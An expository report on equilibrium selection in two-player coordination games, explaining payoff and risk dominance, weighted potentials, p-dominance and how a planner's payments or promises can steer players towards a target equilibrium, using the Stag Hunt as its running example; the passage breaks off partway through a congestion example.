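# Equilibrium selection in two-player games, and how a planner's payments can shift play from one equilibrium to another

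## Two-player games with more than one equilibrium, and what a payment changes

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Game theorists usually predict that players will reach a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no player would gain by changing only their own action. Many games have several equilibria, and the theory of equilibrium selection is about which one the players will reach. This matters in practice when someone outside the game prefers one of them. For example, two firms might settle on either of two technical standards, and a regulator might want the newer one. In this report, a planner is an outsider who can change the players' payoffs with payments or taxes but cannot choose their actions, and the target is the equilibrium the planner wants. How much the planner must offer depends on what the players would have done without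 the offer and on how sure the planner wants to be that they will reach the target.

### Basic definitions

In its simplest form, a two-player game consists of two players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every pair of actions. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player wants that outcome, for whatever reason. The players choose simultaneously, which means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains, that each chooses without knowing the other's choice. A game is still simultaneous if one player moves an hour after the other without having learned the first player's choice.

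An action is a best response to a belief about the other player if no other action has a higher expected payoff under that belief. One action strictly dominates another if it has a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A strictly dominated action is never a best response, so a player can rule it out without any belief about the opponent. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) uses a weaker definition of dominance, in which the better action's payoff is never lower and is higher for at least one of the other player's actions.

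A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions in which each is a best response to the other. It is strict if each player's action is the only best response, so that a player who deviates alone does worse. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. An equilibrium is mixed if at least one player randomises, and pure otherwise. Strict equilibria are always pure. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002), a long survey of the field, starts from this theorem.

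### The Stag–Hare game

The running example comes from Rousseau, who described hunters who must all keep to their posts to catch a deer, though a passing hare may tempt any of them away. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives the two-person version the payoffs below. Two hunters who catch a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after a stag alone gets 0. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

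| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches alone drops from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches alone drops from 3 to 0. Stag–Stag and Hare–Hare are therefore both strict equilibria. The two mismatched outcomes are not equilibria, because either hunter would gain by switching to match the other.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium. If the other hunter chooses Stag with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 4*p* on average and hunting hare yields 3, so the two are equal at *p* = 3/4. When both hunters choose Stag with this probability, neither can do better by changing, but the equilibrium isn't strict because either action would do equally well. The hunters choose different actions with probability 3/8, and each has an expected payoff of only 3, which hunting hare would guarantee.

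The figure of 3/4 is more useful as a threshold. Van Damme points out that a mixed strategy can represent one player's uncertainty about the other as well as deliberate randomising. On that reading, a hunter should hunt stag if they think the chance of the other doing so is above 3/4, and otherwise hare. Skyrms's example is a cautious hunter who has no idea what the other will do and treats both choices as equally likely. Stag then has an expected payoff of 2, compared with a certain 3 for hare, so the hunter chooses hare.

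### Two other games with several equilibria

In Battle of the Sexes, unlike the Stag–Hare game, the players disagree about which equilibrium is better. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the prize fight and the other the ballet. Going together gives 3 to the one whose favourite it is and 2 to the other, and going separately gives both nothing. Both joint outings are strict equilibria, so a planner who targets one of them also chooses which partner gets the higher payoff. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each goes to their own favourite with probability 3/5. They then miss each other with probability 13/25 and expect 6/5 each, which is less than the 2 either would get by joining the other at the other's favourite.

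Chicken also differs in that each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. The best response to Swerve is Straight and the best response to Straight is Swerve, so in each pure equilibrium one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Monderer and Tennenholtz's opening example has the same pattern of best responses without the danger of a crash. Two users choose between a fast line and a slow one, and each line runs at half speed when they share it. In either pure equilibrium, one user takes each line.

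### Why equilibrium reasoning does not choose

The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't rank Stag–Stag against Hare–Hare. Both are equilibria because neither player gains by changing their action alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the problem with a game that should be easier to predict, in which matching on one action pays both players 10, matching on the other pays both players 1, and failing to match pays nothing. Almost anyone would expect the players to match on the action that pays 10. But matching on the other action is also an equilibrium, and Nash equilibrium alone treats the two as equally good predictions. Choosing between them requires an extra principle, and in the Stag–Hare game the obvious extra principles conflict, because the equilibrium that pays more also requires the riskier action.

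Nash gave one of the main arguments for using equilibrium to predict play. He reasoned that a rational prediction should be unique and that players who know it should have no motive to depart from it, so the prediction must be an equilibrium. Van Damme observes that this argument runs into difficulty when a game has several equilibria, because it then needs a theory that selects one and a reason for each player to believe that the other uses the same theory. Game theorists have proposed many refinements, which are extra tests that rule out equilibria resting on fragile assumptions, such as threats nobody would carry out. These tests do not help choose between the two pure equilibria of the Stag–Hare game, because both are strict, and a strict equilibrium passes all the tests that van Damme surveys.

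Rationality alone does not ensure equilibrium play either, because the players also need correct beliefs about each other's choices, as the encyclopedia's entry on epistemic foundations stresses. If one hunter is sure that the other will hunt stag, and the other is sure that the first will hunt hare, both choose a best response to what they believe, but the first hunts stag alone and goes home with nothing. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, construct a larger game in which this sort of mismatch hurts both players. Its two equilibria have payoffs of (4, 2) and (3, 5). If each player picks at random between the two equilibrium actions, both average 1.75, although either could have secured 2 by playing safe.

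The prediction therefore depends on the hunters' beliefs about each other, and the payoffs do not determine those beliefs. Skyrms says that hare hunters will become stag hunters only if each changes their mind about the other, and that rational-choice game theory, as people usually understand it, does not explain how that would happen. A planner with money can at least change how confident each hunter must be that the other will hunt stag before choosing to do the same.

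### How a payment changes the matrix

A payment adds to or subtracts from the payoffs in some cells of the game. This treatment assumes that the players value money on the same scale as the other things in their payoffs, that the planner can see which actions they took, and that they believe the planner will pay. Monderer and Tennenholtz state all three assumptions explicitly. Their work depends heavily on the last one, because the planner's only source of power in it is a reputation for keeping promises.

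The planner has three instruments. The first two are own-action payments, which don't depend on what the other player does. A subsidy pays a player for choosing, say, Stag, and a tax charges a player for choosing, say, Hare. The third, an outcome-contingent promise, pays a player an amount that depends on what both players did, such as compensation for a hunter who chose Stag when the other chose Hare. Only the tax requires authority over the players. Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider can only promise sums of zero or more, while *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (2023) studies a principal (its word for a planner) who can impose taxes.

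The table shows what each instrument does to one hunter's payoffs. The sizes are chosen to make a point.

| | Stag, other plays Stag | Stag, other plays Hare | Hare, other plays Stag | Hare, other plays Hare | Confidence needed to play Stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Subsidy of 1 on Stag | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Tax of 1 on Hare | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Promise of 2 to a lone stag hunter | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |

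The three schemes pay or charge in different cells, and they leave the planner with very different bills, yet they have the same effect on the hunter's choice. The reason is that a best response depends only on the difference between the player's own two actions. Write *g*(S) for what a hunter gains by playing Stag instead of Hare when the other plays Stag, and *g*(H) for the same gain when the other plays Hare. Stag is the best response whenever

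*p* · *g*(S) + (1 − *p*) · *g*(H) > 0.

Without payments, the two gains are +1 and −3, so the threshold is 3/4. The subsidy and the tax both change the gains to +2 and −2, because raising one action's payoff by 1 has the same effect on the gains as lowering the other's by 1. The promise changes them to +1 and −1. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the gains, so the promise gives the same threshold as the subsidy and the tax. Van Damme shows more generally that two-by-two games in which both matching outcomes are strict equilibria have the same best responses exactly when the players' thresholds are the same.

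The mixed equilibrium is a poor forecast for the same reason. A subsidy on Stag lowers the probability of Stag in the mixed equilibrium from 3/4 to 1/2, which as a forecast would mean that paying people to hunt stag makes them do it less. The change makes sense if the probability is read as a threshold, because each hunter now prefers Stag when he thinks the other is more than 1/2 likely to choose it, instead of more than 3/4.

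A planner can therefore spend money without changing any incentive. Suppose the planner pays each hunter 2 whenever the *other* one hunts hare. A hunter who expects the other to hunt hare now gets 2 from Stag and 5 from Hare, so Hare is still better by 3. Hargreaves Heap and Seven state the general rule, which they credit to earlier work by Morris and Ui: adding to a player's payoff any amount that depends only on the opponent's action does not change any best response, and so does not change any Nash equilibrium.

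Such a payment can still change which equilibrium the players prefer. With the payment of 2, each hunter gets 5 at Hare–Hare and still gets 4 at Stag–Stag, so both hunters now prefer Hare–Hare, although neither's incentive to choose one action over the other has changed. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) calls this part of the payoffs nonstrategic and shows that it can determine whether an equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. The payment can therefore change a prediction based on which equilibrium pays everyone more, but not one based only on best responses.

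### Three aims for a planner

A planner who asks for both players to choose Stag might want any of three things, which differ considerably in difficulty.

The planner's least demanding aim is for the target to be an equilibrium. In the Stag–Hare game it already is, so the planner doesn't need to do anything. The planner has to act only when players would deviate from the target, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* uses the term E-Nash implementation when at least one equilibrium of the taxed game meets the planner's goal. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023) defines a similar notion, weak implementation, for rewards under a budget. Both papers study games with many rounds, but the distinction applies unchanged to games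 with one round.

The most demanding aim, called unique implementation, is to make the target the only equilibrium left. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games* motivates its own strong version by the risk that players get stuck in a bad equilibrium while a good one exists, as two hunters do when both hunt hare instead of stag. Its definition also requires that at least one equilibrium outcome exist; otherwise a scheme that destroyed every equilibrium would count as a success. The aim also affects the choice of instrument. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* proves that taxes which vary during play can achieve more than fixed ones when every equilibrium has to meet the goal, but not when one is enough.

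In the Stag–Hare game, unique implementation requires the planner to eliminate the Hare–Hare equilibrium. At least one hunter must find Stag the better reply to Hare. Hare's payoff is 3 higher in that case, so the planner must shift the difference by more than 3. At exactly 3, that hunter is indifferent, and Hare–Hare remains an equilibrium, though no longer a strict one. Beyond 3, Stag strictly dominates Hare for that hunter, the other hunter's best response is also Stag, and the mixed equilibrium disappears. This approach relies on weak assumptions about how people play. Monderer and Tennenholtz note that the case for expecting equilibrium play is weakest when there are several equilibria, whereas hardly anyone disputes that rational players avoid dominated actions. They go further than uniqueness and look for promised payments that leave each player no undominated actions except those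 the planner wants.

An intermediate aim between these two is to make the target the equilibrium picked by a selection rule, which is any principle that picks one equilibrium in a game with several. The other equilibria can remain as long as the players follow the rule, and the amount the planner must pay depends heavily on which rule they follow. Payoff dominance picks the equilibrium that pays every player more, which is already Stag–Stag, so no payment is needed. Risk dominance compares what the players would lose by deviating alone from each equilibrium. It picks Hare–Hare, so the planner has to pay to shift the selection to Stag–Stag.

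## Payoff dominance, risk dominance and other selection rules

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed both payoff dominance and risk dominance in their book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). They wanted a theory that selects exactly one equilibrium in every game, based only on the game's mathematical structure. As van Damme explains, this means that the context in which people play the game makes no difference. Their full procedure has many stages, but for two players with two actions each and two strict equilibria, it mostly involves comparing the equilibria on these two criteria.

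### The two rules

Call the actions A and B, and suppose that (A, A) and (B, B) are both strict equilibria. Write *u*ᵢ(A, B) for what player *i* gets from playing A when the other plays B. Then (A, A) payoff dominates (B, B) if both players get more there:

*u*₁(A, A) > *u*₁(B, B) and *u*₂(A, A) > *u*₂(B, B).

Risk dominance uses deviation losses, which are what a player loses by leaving an equilibrium alone while the other stays:

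*L*ᵢ(A) = *u*ᵢ(A, A) − *u*ᵢ(B, A) and *L*ᵢ(B) = *u*ᵢ(B, B) − *u*ᵢ(A, B).

Both losses are positive because the equilibria are strict. (A, A) risk dominates (B, B) if its losses have the larger product:

*L*₁(A) · *L*₂(A) > *L*₁(B) · *L*₂(B).

If the products are equal, neither equilibrium risk dominates the other. In the Stag–Hare game the two rules disagree.

| | Stag–Stag | Hare–Hare |
|---|---|---|
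| Payoff to each hunter | 4 | 3 |
| Deviation loss of each hunter | 4 − 3 = 1 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Product of the losses | 1 | 9 |

Stag–Stag is payoff dominant and Hare–Hare is risk dominant. The two criteria disagree because a hunter who chases a stag alone gets 0, which matters for risk dominance but not for payoff dominance. If a lone stag hunter got more than 2, the loss from leaving Hare–Hare would fall below 1, and Stag–Stag would be both payoff dominant and risk dominant.

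### Where the product comes from

Multiplying losses looks arbitrary at first, but the product follows from a simple story about two players who don't know what to expect of each other. Let *c*ᵢ be the confidence that player *i* needs in the other playing A before A becomes the better choice. In terms of the losses,

*c*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ(B) / (*L*ᵢ(A) + *L*ᵢ(B)),

which is 3/4 for each hunter when A is Stag.

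Harsanyi and Selten imagine that both players know the solution is either (A, A) or (B, B) but not which. Player 1 has some degree of confidence that player 2 will play A, and plays A if it exceeds *c*₁. Player 2 doesn't know how confident player 1 is and treats every level from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Player 2 therefore expects player 1 to play A with probability 1 − *c*₁, and should also play A if 1 − *c*₁ > *c*₂. Going through the same steps with the players swapped gives 1 − *c*₂ > *c*₁, which is the same inequality. So both players choose A when

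*c*₁ + *c*₂ < 1,

and both choose B when the sum is above 1. Substituting the formula for *c*ᵢ and multiplying out gives the product rule. In the Stag–Hare game, each hunter expects the other to hunt stag with probability 1/4 and would need 3/4, so both hunt hare.

In a symmetric game the players need the same confidence, so the condition becomes *c* < 1/2. This gives a quick test: the risk-dominant action is the best response to a belief that the other player is equally likely to choose either action. The same result comes directly from the losses, because *L*(A) > *L*(B) rearranges to

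½ *u*(A, A) + ½ *u*(A, B) > ½ *u*(B, A) + ½ *u*(B, B).

Skyrms's cautious hunter, who treats both choices as equally likely and so hunts hare, is therefore following risk dominance.

The 50–50 test can fail to select an equilibrium when the players' payoffs differ. Suppose the first hunter has the usual payoffs, but the second is much keener on venison and gets 8 from a shared stag, 1 from a hare and 0 from hunting stag alone. Against a 50–50 opponent, the first hunter prefers Hare and the second prefers Stag. The product rule still selects an equilibrium. The losses are 1 and 7 at Stag–Stag and 3 and 1 at Hare–Hare, so the products are 7 and 3, and Stag–Stag is risk dominant. This is because the second hunter prefers Stag whenever the first is more than 1/8 likely to choose it, so the first can count on them.

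The product of the losses also has an advantage over their sum. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten multiplies both products by ten and leaves their order unchanged, but it could reverse the order of the sums. A selection rule arguably shouldn't depend on the units of a player's payoffs, because the player's choices don't.

Harsanyi and Selten also derived risk dominance from four axioms, which van Damme sets out for this class of games:

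- For any game, either one equilibrium dominates the other or neither does.
- If the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria, neither dominates.
- Two games with the same best responses have the same ranking.
- Raising a player's payoff at an equilibrium can't hurt that equilibrium's ranking, and breaks a tie in its favour.

The proof is short. Best responses depend only on *c*₁ and *c*₂, so by the third axiom the ranking does too. Symmetric games with opposed preferences have *c*₁ + *c*₂ = 1, so their two equilibria tie by the second axiom. Raising a payoff at (A, A) lowers that player's *c*, so by the fourth axiom (A, A) must rank higher whenever the sum is below 1. Of these axioms, payoff dominance violates the third.

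### A payment that affects only payoff dominance

The two rules react differently to the earlier payment of 2 to each hunter whenever the other hunts hare. The payment leaves every best response unchanged and turns the game into:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 2 | 5, 5 |

A hunter who deviates alone from Stag–Stag still loses 4 − 3 = 1, and one who deviates alone from Hare–Hare still loses 5 − 2 = 3. The products of the two hunters' losses are still 1 and 9, so Hare–Hare is still risk dominant. It is now also payoff dominant, as it would be with any bonus above 1.

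This is a serious objection to payoff dominance for anyone who thinks players should reason only about the consequences of their own choices. Whatever a hunter believes the other will do, the bonus gives them no new reason to prefer Hare to Stag. A defender can reply that the bonus does change which equilibrium the hunters would choose together, and that payoff dominance is a theory about what players can achieve by thinking as a pair. The disagreement is about whether rational players may reason as a pair when each controls only their own action.

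The selection rule that players follow can determine whether a planner's payment changes what they play. A bonus of slightly more than 1 each is enough to get Hare–Hare if the players follow payoff dominance, but has no effect if they follow risk dominance. A planner who wants Stag–Stag might instead compensate hunters whose partners hunt hare. Paying all of them, whatever they hunted themselves, doesn't make Stag safer relative to Hare and can destroy the payoff advantage of Stag–Stag. To make Stag safer, the planner must pay only those who chose Stag.

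### Payoff dominance and whether talking helps

Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance. Their theory selects the equilibrium that pays both players more, and uses risk dominance only if there is no such equilibrium. They argued that rational players should be able to rely on each other's collective rationality. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) describes a related defence based on Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the hunters could talk, they would persuade each other to hunt stag, and since both know this, they can choose stag without talking.

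Van Damme and Carlsson think this comes close to assuming the conclusion. They also test intuition with a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, but lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. It is an equilibrium for both of you to accept, and you would both do better than if you both declined. But accepting is worthwhile only if you are more than 90% sure that the stranger will accept too. They suspect that many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

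Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talking might not help at all. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, reproduces his example:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

Both players prefer (B, B), but A is much safer because a player who deviates alone loses 7 at (A, A) and only 1 at (B, B). Suppose the players agree beforehand to play B. Each player wants the other to play B, whether or not they intend to keep the agreement themselves. If they keep it, the other's choice of B gives them 9 instead of 0, and if they break it by playing A, it gives them 8 instead of 7. Both types would therefore propose B, so the listener learns nothing from the proposal about what the other player will do. Aumann concluded that the agreement is not self-enforcing, even though (B, B) is a Nash equilibrium.

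Charness collects several replies to Aumann's argument. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin thought the argument had force but suspected that talk would work anyway. They call a message self-committing if the sender has an incentive to carry it out once the other player believes it. "I will play B" meets that condition, so a sender who expects to be believed does best by telling the truth. Charness observes that Aumann's position and theirs are both consistent, because each depends on whether players start out believing such messages. Farrell also thought that timing might matter. He found Aumann's point compelling if the sender chooses an action before speaking, but less clear if the sender speaks first. Charness's experiment supported Farrell on timing, while Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that agreements were fragile in games like Aumann's.

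The objection is weaker in the Stag–Hare game. A hunter who plans to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and so is indifferent between lying about the plan and telling the truth. A slight dislike of lying would be enough to make the message "I will hunt stag" believable, whereas in Aumann's game that dislike would have to outweigh a possible gain of 1. Small changes in the payoff to Hare can therefore greatly affect whether talk is credible, even when they don't change which equilibrium is payoff dominant or which is risk dominant.

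Harsanyi and Selten discussed Aumann's argument in the postscript to their book. They conceded that free communication might not lead players to the payoff-dominant equilibrium unless payoff dominance was already "part of the rationality concept they are using" (quoted by van Damme). That condition makes payoff dominance an assumption about the players, although the original hope was to derive it from their rationality.

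Harsanyi, who invented the priority rule with Selten, later gave it up. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) proposes measuring how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, using these measures to estimate a theoretical probability for each equilibrium, and selecting the most probable one. In a passage that Charness quotes from the paper, Harsanyi explains that further reflection on Aumann's arguments had convinced him to rely on risk dominance alone, "without any use of payoff-dominance". His change of mind doesn't refute the rule, and Aumann's argument is about whether players can create trust by talking, which leaves open whether they might trust each other from the start. But a planner can't appeal to Harsanyi and Selten's joint authority for the view that rational players will reach Stag–Stag unaided.

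### How much risk dominance assumes

Risk dominance also rests on a questionable assumption, that a confused player treats all levels of confidence in the other as equally likely. Two hunters who both know that Stag–Stag pays more might reasonably think the other will probably hunt stag. In the Stag–Hare game, modest optimism wouldn't be enough to make them hunt stag, because each needs to be 3/4 sure of the other. But in a game where each needed to be only 0.55 sure, it could reverse the rule's prediction. The case for risk dominance is therefore stronger when the products of the losses are far apart.

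Game theorists have also derived risk dominance without this assumption about beliefs. They have used models in which players observe the payoffs with a little noise, and models in which populations learn and occasionally make mistakes. Both can lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which makes it harder to dismiss the rule as the product of one odd assumption.

If the numbers in a matrix are amounts of money, players who dislike risk may rank the equilibria differently from players who care only about averages. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Playing It Safe*, give an example in which one action pays 16 or 0 and the other pays 7 or 8, depending on the opponent's action. If the opponent is equally likely to play either action, the average payments are 8 and 7.5, so the first action is risk dominant. If each player's utility is the square root of the money, the average utilities are 2 and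 about 2.74, so the second action is risk dominant.

They also work out when greater risk aversion can't cause such a reversal. One action counts as safer than another if its payoffs lie between the other's best and worst payoffs. If the safer action is risk dominant, it remains so however risk averse the players become. Hare always pays 3 and Stag pays 4 or 0, so Hare is the safer action, and risk aversion can only strengthen the selection of Hare–Hare. If the hunters are risk neutral, a payment of 1 for choosing Stag makes the two actions equally good against a 50–50 opponent. With square-root utility the payment has to be 4/3, so a planner who estimates the subsidy from money payoffs alone will tend to offer too little.

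Even when the two rules agree, their prediction can be wrong. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports a laboratory game in which only half the subjects chose the action that both rules favoured.

### The weighted potential

Risk dominance has another description that is useful for working out payments. A game has a weighted potential if there is one function *P* of the pair of actions, and a positive weight *w*ᵢ for each player, such that whenever player *i* alone switches action,

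change in player *i*'s payoff = *w*ᵢ × change in *P*.

A single function, *P*, then describes both players' incentives. If both weights are 1, *P* is an exact potential, a concept that van Damme credits to Monderer and Lloyd Shapley. A strategy pair that maximizes a potential is always an equilibrium, because any switch that benefited the player making it would raise the potential further.

Every two-by-two game in which (A, A) and (B, B) are strict equilibria has a weighted potential. To find it, start at (B, B) and go round the four cells, changing one player's action at a time:

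1. Player 1 switches from B to A while player 2 plays B. Player 1 loses *L*₁(B), so *P* falls by *L*₁(B)/*w*₁.
2. Player 2 switches from B to A while player 1 plays A. Player 2 gains *L*₂(A), so *P* rises by *L*₂(A)/*w*₂.
3. Player 1 switches back to B while player 2 plays A. Player 1 loses *L*₁(A), so *P* falls by *L*₁(A)/*w*₁.
4. Player 2 switches back to B while player 1 plays B. Player 2 gains *L*₂(B), so *P* rises by *L*₂(B)/*w*₂.

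The players are now back at (B, B), so the changes in *P* must add up to zero. This requires

(*L*₁(A) + *L*₁(B)) / *w*₁ = (*L*₂(A) + *L*₂(B)) / *w*₂.

Setting each weight to *w*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ(A) + *L*ᵢ(B) satisfies the equation. This weight is the amount by which the other player's action changes player *i*'s incentive to choose A, because player *i*'s gain from choosing A instead of B is *L*ᵢ(A) when the other plays A and −*L*ᵢ(B) when the other plays B. Any other weights that satisfy the equation must be proportional to these.

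Setting *P* to 0 at (B, B) gives the following values, with player 1 choosing the row:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 − *c*₁ − *c*₂ | −*c*₁ |
| **B** | −*c*₂ | 0 |

The potential is always below 0 in the two mismatched cells, so its maximum is at one of the equilibria. It is at (A, A) if *c*₁ + *c*₂ < 1 and at (B, B) if *c*₁ + *c*₂ > 1. These are also the conditions for risk dominance, so the potential is highest at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

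Both hunters in the Stag–Hare game have a weight of 4, and because the weights are equal, the game also has an exact potential, found by multiplying the values in the table by 4. Adding 3 to every cell leaves the differences between cells unchanged and makes the potential 0 when the hunters mismatch, 1 at Stag–Stag and 3 at Hare–Hare, where the last two values are again the deviation losses. In the game with the keen second hunter, the weights are 4 and 8, so there is no exact potential, but the weighted potential is 1/8 at Stag–Stag and 0 at Hare–Hare.

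The potential does not measure how well off the players are. The hunters' total payoff is 8 at Stag–Stag and 6 at Hare–Hare, but the potential is higher at Hare–Hare. The existence of a maximum also does not show that players will reach it. The potential is useful to a planner because it reduces the problem to one number. In the Stag–Hare game, payments that keep the weights equal must raise the exact potential of Stag–Stag by more than 2 relative to Hare–Hare for risk dominance to select Stag–Stag.

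### When payoff dominance gives no answer

Payoff dominance can't select an equilibrium when the players prefer different ones. In Battle of the Sexes, each joint outing gives one partner 3 and the other 2, so neither outing is better for both. Risk dominance, which compares the products of the players' losses from deviating, doesn't select one either. Going separately gives both partners 0, so a partner who deviates loses their whole payoff, and the product is 6 for each outing. Risk dominance also produces a tie in Chicken, where each driver loses 1 by deviating from either pure equilibrium, so both products are 1.

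Risk dominance does select an equilibrium once the players' stakes differ. In games like this one, where players who fail to match get nothing, it selects the equilibrium with the larger product of payoffs. If the ballet fan got 4 instead of 3 from a joint evening at the ballet, the products would be 6 for the fight and 8 for the ballet, so the rule would select the ballet. Nash had earlier proposed maximizing the same product as a solution to bargaining problems, and van Damme notes that Harsanyi and Selten designed their theory partly to reproduce his result.

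Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects the mixed equilibrium in the original, symmetric version, because a theory based only on the mathematics cannot favour one partner. This result is unattractive because both partners do worse than they would at either joint outing.

Lahiri (2026), in *Stochastic Dominance and Generalized Risk-Dominance for 2×2 Coordination Games*, tries to avoid this kind of failure. When the 50–50 test is applied to each player separately, the couple go to different places, so Lahiri proposes letting a player believe that the other leans towards a particular action. If the lean is strong enough, both choose the same outing. But the mismatch comes from testing the players separately, since the two outings tie under Harsanyi and Selten's product rule. The proposal also shows only which beliefs would support each equilibrium. It doesn't select one, because reversing the lean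 leads to the other outing.

People often solve such problems using information that the payoff matrix leaves out. Schelling called an equilibrium a focal point if it stands out to the players for a shared reason, such as a custom, a label or a precedent. In his best-known example, people who had to meet in New York without having agreed on a place tended to choose Grand Central Station at noon. The background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics describes his work as complementary to Nash's existence proof. Schelling worked out the equilibria of interesting kinds of games and asked whether one could learn anything from them about real economic and social life.

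Focal points conflict with Harsanyi and Selten's requirement that only the mathematics should matter. If the couple went to the ballet last week, "take turns" may be enough to settle on the fight, although the payoffs haven't changed. A planner can sometimes use this without spending anything, by publicly recommending one equilibrium. The recommendation should work best in games like Battle of the Sexes, where each partner wants to match the other and risks little by following it. In the Stag–Hare game, a recommendation to hunt stag has to make each hunter at least 3/4 sure that the other will hunt stag. Stag–Stag may already be focal because it has higher payoffs, as the tacit-bargaining argument suggests, but whether that makes the hunters sure enough depends on the people involved.

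### Larger games and p-dominance

The selection rules are hard to extend beyond two-by-two games. With more actions, players' first responses to their initial beliefs may not form an equilibrium, so Harsanyi and Selten add a procedure that gradually adjusts beliefs and plans until they agree. Van Damme points out that the resulting ranking can be circular, with one equilibrium risk dominating a second, the second dominating a third, and the third dominating the first.

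The theories also stop agreeing when players are added. Van Damme and Carlsson compare four approaches for a stag hunt in which a successful hunt pays 1 and hunting hare pays a fixed amount *x*. With two players, all four select Stag when *x* is below 1/2. They all select Hare in the Stag–Hare game, which corresponds to *x* = 3/4. But if three hunters must all cooperate, the cut-off ranges from 1/4 to 1/2 depending on the theory, and it is about 0.38 under Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance. The strong support for risk dominance in two-player games therefore doesn't necessarily extend to games with more players.

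Van Damme reports a proof by Henk Norde and colleagues that no selection rule can discard any Nash equilibria if it always gives an answer, has a lone player maximise their payoff, and is consistent. Consistency, which seems a reasonable requirement, means that if some players commit to their part of a game's solution, the rest of that solution is still the solution of the game that remains. The result holds because any equilibrium the rule rejects can be part of the only equilibrium of a larger game. The rule would have to accept it in the larger game and then reject it once the extra players had committed, which violates consistency.

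*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Morris, Rob and Shin, 1995) introduced p-dominance, a concept that extends naturally to games with many actions. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best response whenever that player thinks the other will play their part with probability at least *p*. With a smaller *p*, players need less trust in each other. Stag–Stag is 3/4-dominant and Hare–Hare is 1/4-dominant. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that is p-dominant for some *p* below 1/2.

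The two concepts can give different results when players differ, because p-dominance depends on whichever player needs more confidence, while risk dominance adds the two requirements together. With the keen second hunter, Stag–Stag is still only 3/4-dominant, because the first hunter's payoffs haven't changed. Hare–Hare is 7/8-dominant, because the second hunter would hunt hare only if at least 7/8 sure that the other would too. Stag–Stag is risk dominant, but neither equilibrium is *p*-dominant for any *p* below 1/2.

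Shin and colleagues used p-dominance to study players who are unsure what the others know. They showed that an equilibrium is the only one selected if its *p* is below the belief potential, a number that depends on the players' information. A planner can also use *p* to measure how much a payment reduces the trust players need in each other. For example, the earlier promise of 2 to a lone stag hunter lowers the *p* of Stag–Stag from 3/4 to 1/2, and the planner pays nothing if both hunters then choose Stag.

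## Promises that depend on what both players do

Promising a lone stag hunter more than 2 lowers the confidence each hunter needs in the other below 1/2. With a promise of *t*, Stag has an expected payoff of 4*p* + *t*(1 − *p*), so the threshold is (3 − *t*)/(4 − *t*), which reaches 0 at *t* = 3. Above 3, a hunter prefers Stag whatever they believe about the other, so the selection rule no longer matters. If both hunt stag, the planner still pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz worked out when a planner can get a result like this for free and how much it must pay otherwise. They called this k-implementation, where *k* is the most the planner may actually have to pay.

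### Influence through promises alone

Monderer and Tennenholtz had in mind a planner, such as a network manager, who can't rewrite the network's protocol and can influence play only by promising each player a payment that depends on both players' actions. If the planner sees the actions and the players trust the promises, the approach requires only that neither player chooses a weakly dominated action. A player therefore doesn't need to predict what the other will do.

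A scheme of promises implements a target if, once the promises are made, every action outside the target is dominated. The cost of a scheme is the most the planner could owe when the players choose undominated actions. Promises attached to other outcomes don't add to the cost, however large they are.

The earlier example of congestion, with two users and two lines, shows why this matters.

| | Fast | Slow |
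|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The planner wants the two users to choose different lines and doesn't mind who gets the fast one. It promises 10 to the first user if both choose Fast, and 10 to the second user if both choose Slow.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

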